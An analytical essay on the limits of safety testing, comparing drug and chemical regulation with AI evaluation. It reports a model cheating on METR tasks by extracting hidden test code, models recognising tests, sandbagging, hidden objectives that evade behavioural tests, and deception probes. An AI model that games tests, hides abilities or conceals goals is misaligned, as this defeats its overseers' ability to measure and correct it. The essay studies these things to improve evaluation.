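On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in a London trial unit received TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells by binding to a receptor called CD28. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that all six had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes and were critically ill within 12 to 16 hours, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

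The dose had looked very cautious, as the figures in Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, show.

| Step | Dose (mg per kg) |
|---|---|
| Highest dose with no observed harm in monkeys | 50 |
| Equivalent human dose | 16 |
| After a tenfold safety factor | 1.6 |
| Dose the men received | 0.1 |
| Starting dose based on the drug's action in the human body | about 0.001 |

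The men received a sixteenth of the calculated safe dose and a five-hundredth of what the monkeys had tolerated. But the calculation did not account for how the antibody works. At the men's dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram, the blood of a 70 kg man would contain about 20 antibody molecules for every CD28 receptor, enough to occupy about 90% of the receptors. That may be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but for one that activates it, Sims suggests starting below 10% occupancy, which means a dose about a hundred times smaller than the men received.

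The monkeys had seemed a good model because their CD28 receptor closely resembles the human one. Nobody knew in 2006 that the T cells that caused the reaction in the men lack this receptor in those monkeys, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, a review that discusses the case. So the monkeys could not have had the reaction at any dose. A safety factor can allow for a species that is ten or a hundred times less sensitive, but not for one that lacks the mechanism of harm.

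An official expert group in Britain concluded that TeGenero's animal and laboratory studies met regulatory requirements but failed to predict a safe dose. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that government scientists reproduced the trial reaction in human cells after six months, so regulators could now require a test that would have revealed the danger.

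In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* for first trials in humans, which it revised in 2017. The guideline puts more weight on whether the test animals are relevant to humans, and on basing the starting dose on the lowest dose expected to have an effect in people. It also covers how investigators should increase the dose and where they should stop. Spacing out the volunteers' doses matters too. In London the infusions started 10 minutes apart, and the first severe headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, when most of the men had already received the drug.

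### A better heart rhythm and more deaths

Extrapolation can also fail when a treatment is tested on the patients it is meant for. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. Nobody knew whether this saved lives, so the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared three such drugs with placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989).

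The trial's design favoured the drugs. The investigators first gave them to everyone and randomised only the patients who responded, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Even so, they stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped the third drug, moricizine, in 1991 for the same reason.

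The extra beats were a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. They predicted death, but this didn't mean removing them would prevent it, and the drugs had other effects on the heart. Only a trial that counted deaths could show this. Afterwards, experts recommended against using drugs of the same class as encainide and flecainide in patients with coronary artery disease (Healio's *CAST Trial*).

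### What an AI benchmark stands in for

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety benchmark is a surrogate, like the extra heartbeats, so a company can raise its model's score without reducing the harm the score is supposed to track. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. Safety scores tend to rise as models become more capable overall, so ordinary progress can look like progress on safety. Models can deliberately underperform and conceal a dangerous ability. Fixed questions can't capture harms that build up over a long exchange with a user.

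Scores can also depend on details that should make no difference. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, took 160 harmful requests from an established safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing features such as capital letters and the introductory sentence. They gave every version to 11 models and had another model judge whether each of the 35,200 replies was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points across versions, and for one it varied by 20. Some models refused a request in one form and answered it in another that differed by a few words.

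Stanovsky and colleagues contrast this with crash tests, where engineers can expect a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h to also protect them at 60.

### Why AI has no safety factor

The toxicologist's division by 100 works, when it does, because dose has the same unit in rats and people, harm normally increases with dose, and toxicologists have long experience of how species differ. AI developers have no accepted unit of dose. Candidates include the number of attempts, the hours of access, the computing power a model uses and the skill of the user. An attacker's chance of success probably rises with all of them, but nobody has established by how much. A change of capitalisation can turn a model's refusal into an answer, so developers can't assume that a small difference from the test conditions will have a small effect.

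Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the level of ability it considers critical, so they resemble a safety factor. But the size of the gap is a matter of judgement, with no record of how quickly models cross it or how much tests underestimate their abilities.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest something closer to a dose-response curve. Researchers would measure how much older models help people with harmful tasks, relate this to the models' benchmark scores, and use the relationship to predict how much a new model would help. This could show which models need a full study, but it extrapolates in a more dangerous direction than toxicology does. Toxicologists usually start from doses high enough to cause harm and estimate the effect of lower ones, whereas AI developers would start from weaker models and predict the effect of stronger ones. If a new ability appears suddenly, the older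 data won't predict it.

### Can benchmarks support rules made before release?

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot show before release that a model is safe, and that rules which assume otherwise will certify unsafe systems. They would instead regulate how models are used, requiring human oversight and audits of the system's real outputs for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, and clear warnings to users for low-risk uses.

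Their experiment shows only that a score from one wording is unreliable. Testers can use many wordings and report the worst result, as Stanovsky and colleagues did. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), so the size of the effect in today's frontier models is an open question. A poor score is informative even if a good one isn't, so regulators could hold back a model that fails a benchmark without treating a pass as proof of safety.

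Relying on human oversight and audits of real outputs also requires evidence from before release. Someone has to show that the overseers notice the system's errors, and audits happen only after people have been exposed to the outputs. Finding a problem then may be acceptable for an error in a summary, but it is too late for help with a weapon. After the TGN1412 trial, regulators still required testing before human trials, but asked for more relevant tests and smaller first steps.

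### Trials with human users

For many of the worst harms, the outcome of interest is what a person can do with a model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues call the increase "uplift" and propose measuring it in experiments with at least three groups:

- people who work without the model but have ordinary tools such as a search engine
- the model on its own
- people who work with the model

The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. The results for the model alone show whether the people contribute anything. If there is no group without the model to compare against, experts' ratings, such as the 0-to-4 scores specialists gave Mythos 5.1, reflect how helpful the model seemed, not how much it improved their performance.

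Vaccaro and colleagues want such trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The number of participants needed depends heavily on the size of that uplift. If 10% of people succeed at a task without the model, the standard approximation gives about 28 people in each of the two groups to detect a fivefold uplift, to 50%. Detecting a twofold uplift, to 20%, takes about 325 per group. If only 1% succeed without it, detecting even a fivefold uplift takes about 470 per group.

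They also recommend that a company claiming a model gives no important uplift should have to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance. The FDA's diabetes policy used the same logic. If the limit is a ratio of 5 and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 3.8, the model passes. If the interval runs from 0.6 to 7, the trial is inconclusive. Neither result is statistically significant, because both intervals include 1, the ratio for no effect.

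The ratio becomes infinite when nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible and deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, the lack of successes could easily be luck. If 3% of people can do the task unaided, a group of 28 has a 43% chance of including nobody who can.

As of January 2026, completed studies fell well short of this design. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed uplift evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found too few participants, missing comparison groups and inconsistent scoring. A reported uplift near 1 from such a study is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that the small octreotide trial was weak evidence that two treatments were equal.

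Better trials would still depend on extrapolation, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon and instead use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that performance on one such task predicts performance on others, for example by requiring it to explain more than 25% of the variation. A task that only just met this standard would leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. Trials can also take months, and a company may have released a new model by the time the results arrive.

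### Three estimates for one model

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. The nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, on software tasks. METR summarises performance as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

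| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. The missing data is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

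The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work on long projects should count cheating as failure. But finding hidden code and exploiting a flawed test are abilities too, and someone worried about cyberattacks would be wrong to score them as zero. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the lowest estimate may not measure ability alone.

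METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests mostly on prior knowledge.

### When a model recognises the test

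METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. Other developers and researchers have reported similar behaviour, including Anthropic for Mythos 5.2. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, although this recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves differently.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, however well designed, can't establish that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues but conceals. A model that hides such a goal throughout testing produces the same test record as a model without one. In the terms of Kaur's calculation, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 1. Similarly, the monkeys given TGN1412 would have stayed healthy whether or not the drug was safe for people.

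The argument is sound for a model that conceals its goal perfectly, but not every model with a hidden objective would do so. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, that 3 in 10 such models would hide it in every test, and that the tests catch 95% of the rest. A clean result then reduces the probability from 10% to about 3.6%. Tests that caught all the rest would reduce it to about 3.2%, the lowest that testing of this kind could reach. So behavioural tests do provide evidence of absence, up to a limit. That limit depends on how many such models would hide successfully, which these tests can't measure.

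Seth and Sankarapu restrict their claim to the most serious risks. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased against a group or can perform a particular task. Their account of what the law requires is more debatable. California's SB 53, one of their main examples, does not require companies to prove that a model has no hidden objective, and they acknowledge that a company can often meet the letter of a law through its own documentation.

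METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. OpenAI also found incidents while monitoring the model's internal use and shared them with METR. METR took this as a sign that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. The inference is reasonable for this model, but METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer incidents could mean that a model is safer or that it hides misbehaviour better, and METR doubts that testing before release can tell which without deep access to a company's internal systems.

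### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering. One common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from known examples, such as honest and deceptive replies. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also describe an experiment in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data, but it is unclear how much of their advantage came from the tools and how much from the data.

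Even an accurate probe can give mostly false alarms if deception is rare. If 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches at least 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 honest replies, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. A company could use the flags to decide which replies to investigate, but it couldn't treat a flag as proof of deception.

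Models often represent several concepts with the same internal units, which makes individual units hard to interpret. Some more ambitious methods for separating the concepts have performed worse than simple probes. Seth and Sankarapu therefore don't believe that the study of model internals can yet fill the gap they describe. They propose limiting in law how much weight behavioural evidence can carry. They also propose that outside organisations add probes, and comparisons of a model before and after training, to the voluntary testing they already do. These testers would need access to the model's internals, which most don't routinely have.

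Using a probe also requires extrapolation. Researchers usually train it on deception they have staged or can recognise, then rely on it to detect deception they can't recognise. Good results on the known examples don't show that a model concealing a goal for its own reasons would produce the same internal pattern.

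## Keeping test results honest

The rule of three and the likelihood ratio both assume that whoever judges a safety claim sees every result. Suppose 40 teams each test a useless drug, and each trial has a 2.5% chance of looking successful by luck. On average, one will. If the other 39 teams don't publish their results, doctors will find a single trial, properly run and accurately reported, in favour of a drug that does nothing. Safety claims are especially vulnerable to this problem, because a test that finds no harm is evidence of safety only if a bad result would have been reported.

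### Invented data

The crudest way to corrupt test results is to fabricate them. In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, was one of the largest toxicology testing firms in the United States, and companies relied on its animal studies as evidence that drugs, pesticides and other chemicals were safe. From 1976, federal investigators found that its staff had fabricated data and replaced dead animals with new ones partway through studies. Some records listed animals as "TBD", for "too badly decomposed", because nobody had examined them in time. Regulators audited the firm's studies and judged about seven in ten invalid. A jury convicted three former officials of fraud in 1983.

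The fraud lasted because regulators read the firm's reports and not its raw data. The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, and other agencies and countries adopted similar ones. The main requirements are:

- A named study director takes responsibility for the whole study and follows a protocol written in advance.
- A quality assurance unit, whose staff do not work on the study, checks it and keeps a master list of the laboratory's studies.
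- Staff record raw data as they collect it, and sign, date and explain any later change.
- The laboratory keeps the data and tissue samples, so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened.

These rules make it much harder to report results from animals that never existed, but they do not ensure that a study is well designed. A laboratory can comply fully while using too few animals, or a species in which the harm cannot occur, as with the monkeys that received TGN1412. Compliance is also expensive, and university laboratories rarely attempt it. A regulator who treats compliance as a mark of quality will therefore tend to give company studies more weight than academic ones, even when the academic researchers asked a better question.

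### Trials that nobody published

Honest laboratories can still produce a misleading literature. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) measured how misleading it was for antidepressants. The researchers took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs and looked for matching journal articles. The FDA sees trials that journals don't, because companies give it their protocols before the trials start and must report all the results to win approval.

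| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed positive. The FDA considered only 51% of the full set of trials, including unpublished ones, positive. The drugs did beat placebo in the FDA's data, but their average effect was 32% larger in the journals. The comparison can't show who was responsible, since some companies may never have submitted an article and some editors may have rejected one.

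Selective reporting can hide a product's harms as well as its failure to work. SmithKline Beecham concealed results showing that paroxetine, one of the 12 drugs, did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*. The FDA later required its strongest type of warning on the drug's label.

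The main remedy is for investigators to register a trial in a public database before enrolling patients and state the outcome by which they will judge it. Anyone can then see if they never report results or report a different outcome. The United States opened its database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few investigators used it until leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post results.

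In a follow-up under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of unsuccessful trials that companies reported openly had risen from 11% to 47%, but six of the 15 unsuccessful trials were still unpublished. The new rules may not explain all of this large improvement, because lawsuits and bad publicity had also put pressure on antidepressant makers.

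### Results that change on the way to print

Another two of those 15 trials were published as a success. They tested the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, one in Europe and one in the United States, and neither found a significant benefit under the planned analysis. The published article pooled them and used a different method of handling dropouts, which made the combined result significant. It reported that result in the abstract and the two separate failures on the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials using the planned method, the benefit was 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28.

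The alternative method was respectable, but a company that can choose between two respectable methods after seeing the data has two chances of success, and the usual error rate is calculated for only one. Registering the outcome doesn't fully solve this, because the entry may not specify how the investigators will analyse it.

### How well sponsors obey

An internal analysis published by the FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably have to report them. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, found no record of a fine in the previous five years. Lawyers told Al-Faruque that some sponsors don't know they have to post results or forget the deadline. In October the agency sent formal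 noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Compliance is no better in Europe. In the EU's new trial database, sponsors had posted results on time for 49.6% of trials, and full results for only 42%, according to Pharmvestnik's *В Европе результаты половины КИ публикуют с нарушением правил раскрытия информации*. Some had uploaded blank files, or notes that the analysis wasn't finished, long after the 12-month deadline. Pkhakadze (2026) reports in *Key Finding* that the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures. The registry is still useful despite poor compliance, because without it nobody could have counted the trials with missing results.

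### Who pays, and what the product competes with

A company can publish every trial exactly as planned and still favour its product through the choice of comparison. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of those paid for by a drug company, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, so which drug looked better depended heavily on who had paid. One way to get such a result is to give the rival drug at too low a dose, which makes it less effective, or too high a dose, which causes more side effects. An international guideline on control groups, ICH E10, warns against unfair doses, but readers can't learn from a registry whether a dose was fair.

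The broadest evidence on funding comes from a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical research. The review covered 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on benefit and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The estimate for harms was too imprecise to show whether the two groups differed (risk ratio 1.37, confidence interval 0.64 to 2.93).

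Company-funded studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better at hiding from patients and doctors who was taking what, so sloppy methods do not explain the difference. The remaining explanations include the choice of comparison, the selection of results to publish, and generous interpretation. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies. A more innocent explanation is that companies put their money into the drugs they have most reason to expect to work. We can't tell from the review how much each of these contributes. Company funding is therefore a reason to examine the comparison closely and check for missing results, but a poor reason to dismiss a study.

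### Studies that reached one regulator and not another

Regulators may also be missing test results. EU law requires a company applying for pesticide approval to submit every toxicity study it has conducted, or to justify leaving one out. Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, checked whether companies comply when they study harm to the developing brain. In these studies, researchers dose rats during pregnancy and nursing, then examine the brains and behaviour of the young. Mie and Rudén found 35 such studies that companies had given to the US EPA and for which the European file was also available. Nine (26%) were missing from the European file, and they found no justification for leaving them out. Three of the nine later affected European decisions, and four more might.

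One of the nine concerned abamectin, an insecticide. Its manufacturer, Syngenta, had a study done in 2005 and repeated in 2007, but European regulators did not have it when they decided to approve the substance in 2008. Five other companies applied to renew the approval in 2016, again without the study. Austria, which was reviewing the application, then asked Syngenta for the study, and European regulators used it to lower the acceptable intake. Some former uses, such as on apples, could expose people to more than the new limit.

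The renewal application for another insecticide, ethoprophos, included all seven other studies of reproduction and development that regulators had considered the first time, but not the one on the developing brain. The EPA had concluded in 2005 that this study showed effects on behaviour at every dose. In 2019 the EU refused to renew the approval, partly because of that study.

None of this proves that companies withheld studies on purpose. When one company owned a study and another applied for renewal, Mie and Rudén could not tell whether the owner had failed to disclose it or the applicant had left it out. Their method also can't detect studies that companies withheld from both regulators, so nobody knows how many of those exist.

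They propose that European authorities compare their files with those of foreign regulators, and check each application against the lists of studies that laboratories keep under Good Laboratory Practice. Both measures would be cheap. More ambitiously, they propose that authorities, rather than companies, commission the studies. Regulators would then know about every study from the start, and companies could no longer influence how the studies are designed.

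### Who wrote the review

Regulators and scientists often rely on review articles, which assess the combined evidence from many studies. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which an employee of Monsanto, which developed Roundup, suggested that the company write a new paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way.

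The journal retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the email became public. By then, other publications had cited the review 614 times. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the editor, Martin van den Berg, first received a complaint in July 2025, from the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes. He retracted the article mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write it without being named as authors. He also objected that its conclusions on cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies although other studies existed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replies that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions.

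In July 2026, 66 authors, most of them toxicologists, called for the journal to reverse its decision. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, make several points:

- The retraction notice identifies no scientific error or proven fraud.
- The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto couldn't share them, and the article disclosed this limitation.
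- Williams's college investigated the claim of ghostwriting in 2017 and found no evidence for it.
- Later reviewers who saw all the studies reached similar conclusions.

The point about competitors' studies is a good answer to the suspicion that Monsanto left them out on purpose. The rest mostly answers a charge that the editor didn't make, since he took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Readers give weight to a review because they believe the people named on it made its judgements. Monsanto would have wanted a favourable review whether or not its product was harmful, so a favourable review written by its staff is very weak evidence that the product is safe. The investigation by Williams's college leaves some doubt about how much the staff wrote, but van den Berg has refused to reverse the retraction.

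One of the later reviews that Borgert and colleagues cite is also in dispute. The same Monsanto email lists its lead author, Helmut Greim, as a possible signatory, and he is one of the 66. The publisher is investigating that review and another paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Both papers' authors stand by their work, and Greim's article listed a Monsanto employee as a co-author. On the critics' side, Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in asking for the two papers to be retracted, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

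The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. The retraction removes one piece of support for the EPA's view, but it is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. Health Canada said its conclusions were unaffected because it had evaluated the underlying research itself (DTN's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025)). The EPA said its new assessment would not rely on the retracted article (The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025)).

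Medical journals now commonly require authors to list everyone who did enough of the work to count as an author and to declare who funded it. But editors can rarely check this information, and in this case the evidence came from a court.

### What AI companies report

AI developers work under few rules of this kind. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice requires a company to register a test before running it or to give the public a list of every test it ran. Outsiders mostly depend on the system card, which the company writes after it knows the results.

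McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, drawn up with advice from 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Among other things, a report should state:

- which results would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability, and whether the company registered its conditions in advance
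- how many questions the test contains and how graders scored the answers, with an example
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were switched on
- how many times the company ran the test and how much the scores varied
- how people did on the same test
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them

Like Good Laboratory Practice, STREAM covers the record of a test and not its design, so a company could satisfy every item with a poor test. Following it would still reveal a lot. Mowshowitz's complaint that the threshold for Mythos 5.2 was unclear concerns the first item. OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows why scoring details matter. OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the new score only if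 OpenAI documents the change.

McCaslin and colleagues also list ways in which a selective report can mislead. A company might publish results only for the version with safeguards, which makes the model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak. In ordinary benchmarks of ability, companies have tried several variants of a model on the same test and compared their own scores with rivals' outdated ones. McCaslin and colleagues say such practices could become a problem in safety tests, but do not claim to have caught companies using them there. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer who runs ten independent versions of the test has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can then truthfully report.

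Fixing the analysis beforehand prevents developers from choosing a method after seeing the results. METR published all three of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and said which followed its usual method. A developer who published only the most convenient estimate would have misled readers, even though the figure was true.

### Can anyone rerun the test?

A reader can assess a test from a good report, but rerunning it requires the questions, the grading rules and access to the same version of the model. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that in AI safety the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. They cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, and no major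 developer adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. They treat the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as the most cooperative case, but even there, important parts of the risk report were redacted.

Their proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors would list each safety claim in a paper and the materials needed to check it. The permitted strength of each claim would depend on who could see those materials.

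| Who can see the test materials | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|
| Everyone | An ordinary empirical finding |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong finding, with qualifications |
| Nobody outside | Background or context only, not that a model is below a danger threshold |

The last row is the most useful part because it would let a company keep its secrets if it accepted a weaker claim. But the proposal would not cover most of the claims companies make about particular models, which appear in system cards that no conference reviews. A regulator or a large customer could apply the same rule to system cards.

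Academic research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, has similar gaps. In a pilot study, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only one met the standard for transparency, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true rate of such citations could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie was the only coder, so the pilot supports little more than the conclusion that independent checks are uncommon. A larger study with two coders and a preregistered protocol is under way.

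### Reasons to withhold

Companies have three serious reasons not to publish everything. The first is misuse, because the prompts that drew dangerous help out of a model could also guide an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company leave such details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body.

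Test questions can also leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memory. In a test of dangerous knowledge, memorised answers raise a false alarm by making a model look more dangerous than it is. A test of refusals can give false assurance, because a model that has learned to refuse the published requests may still answer similar ones. A company can reduce the problem by publishing a few examples and keeping the rest private, but outsiders then can't rerun the full test without the company's cooperation.

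The third reason is commercial. Details of how a model is trained, and of how staff get the best performance out of it, are valuable to competitors. Drug and pesticide companies also worry about competitors, so regulators read their full studies in confidence. But confidentiality can leave a review incomplete even when everyone is honest. If Borgert and colleagues are right, trade secrecy is why the glyphosate review of 2000 left out other companies' cancer studies.

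These reasons apply much less to registration than to publication. Before testing a model, a company could give an outside body a dated list of the tests it plans to run, the number of questions in each and the score that would trigger safeguards, without revealing any questions. Developers could record later changes in dated amendments, as drug investigators do during trials. This would answer their objection that they test many interim versions and invent new tests as they go. Enforcement would be harder. US law has required sponsors to post trial results since 2007, but about 30% of the trials it probably covers still have none, so we should expect at least as many gaps in a voluntary list for AI tests.

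## Joining the evidence into one argument

A company about to release an AI model may have a red-team report, a small trial with human users and a security audit, but somebody still has to explain why together these justify the release. A safety case provides that explanation through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists its four parts: the objective the system must meet, the arguments that it does, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them, so the burden of proof falls on whoever writes the case.

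### A small safety case for an AI model

Suppose a company wants to release a model that knows enough biology to be dangerous, with filters meant to block harmful requests. Its main claim is that, over the next six months, no novice will get substantial help with a biological weapon by using the model through the company's website. A novice might get that help by getting past the filters, by piecing it together from answers that the filters allow, or by reaching a copy of the model that has no filters, so the company needs a sub-claim for each route.

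| Sub-claim | Company's evidence | Reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will get substantial help by beating the filters | Twenty teams each tried for a week and failed | Each team's chance of success could still be as high as 14%, and far more than 20 people will try |
| The answers that the filters allow don't add up to substantial help | On harmless planning tasks, 30 novices with the model did no better than 30 with a search engine | A trial this small would miss a doubling of the success rate, from 10% to 20%, about four times in five |
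| Nobody outside the company can reach the model without its filters | A security firm tried to break in last spring and failed | The company has changed its computer systems since then |

The case holds only for those six months and for this version of the model, these filters and this website. If the company connects the model to new tools in the second month, it needs a new case.

The objection about the security test resembles an example from Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*. Engineers often use an automatic judge to decide whether software has passed a test, and they may have checked the judge thoroughly against the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, the judge would have done just as well on the old version whether or not it can handle the new one, so the check is worth nothing for the changed parts. Bloomfield and Rushby want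 reviewers to apply the logic of the likelihood ratio to every piece of evidence. One measure that they recommend is

(*P*(evidence if true) − *P*(evidence if false)) / (*P*(evidence if true) + *P*(evidence if false))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and evidence that scores 0 is useless. A red team that would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones would fail to break 10% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. Its failure to break a model therefore scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. For a team that would break 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure scores only (0.15 − 0.1) / (0.15 + 0.1), or 0.2.

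A reviewer should also question the step from the three sub-claims to the main claim. That step works only if there is no fourth route, but an employee could hand an unfiltered copy to a friend. Bloomfield and Rushby would make the company add a separate claim, with its own evidence, that its list of routes is complete. They want the conclusion of each step to be certain if its sub-claims are true, and authors to mark any step that falls short.

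These objections weaken the support for a claim without showing that it is false. The company's logs might also contain direct evidence against a claim, such as a record of an outsider using the unfiltered model. A reviewer who reads only the evidence in the case could easily miss it.

### How confidence combines

Suppose the company repairs the case until a reviewer is certain that the list of routes is complete and 95% sure of each of the three sub-claims. The argument needs all three to be true. If no two sub-claims can be false together, the three 5% doubts add up to 15%, and the reviewer can be only 85% sure that all three are true. If the sub-claims are independent, the figure is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. It reaches 95% only if all three sub-claims fail in exactly the same circumstances.

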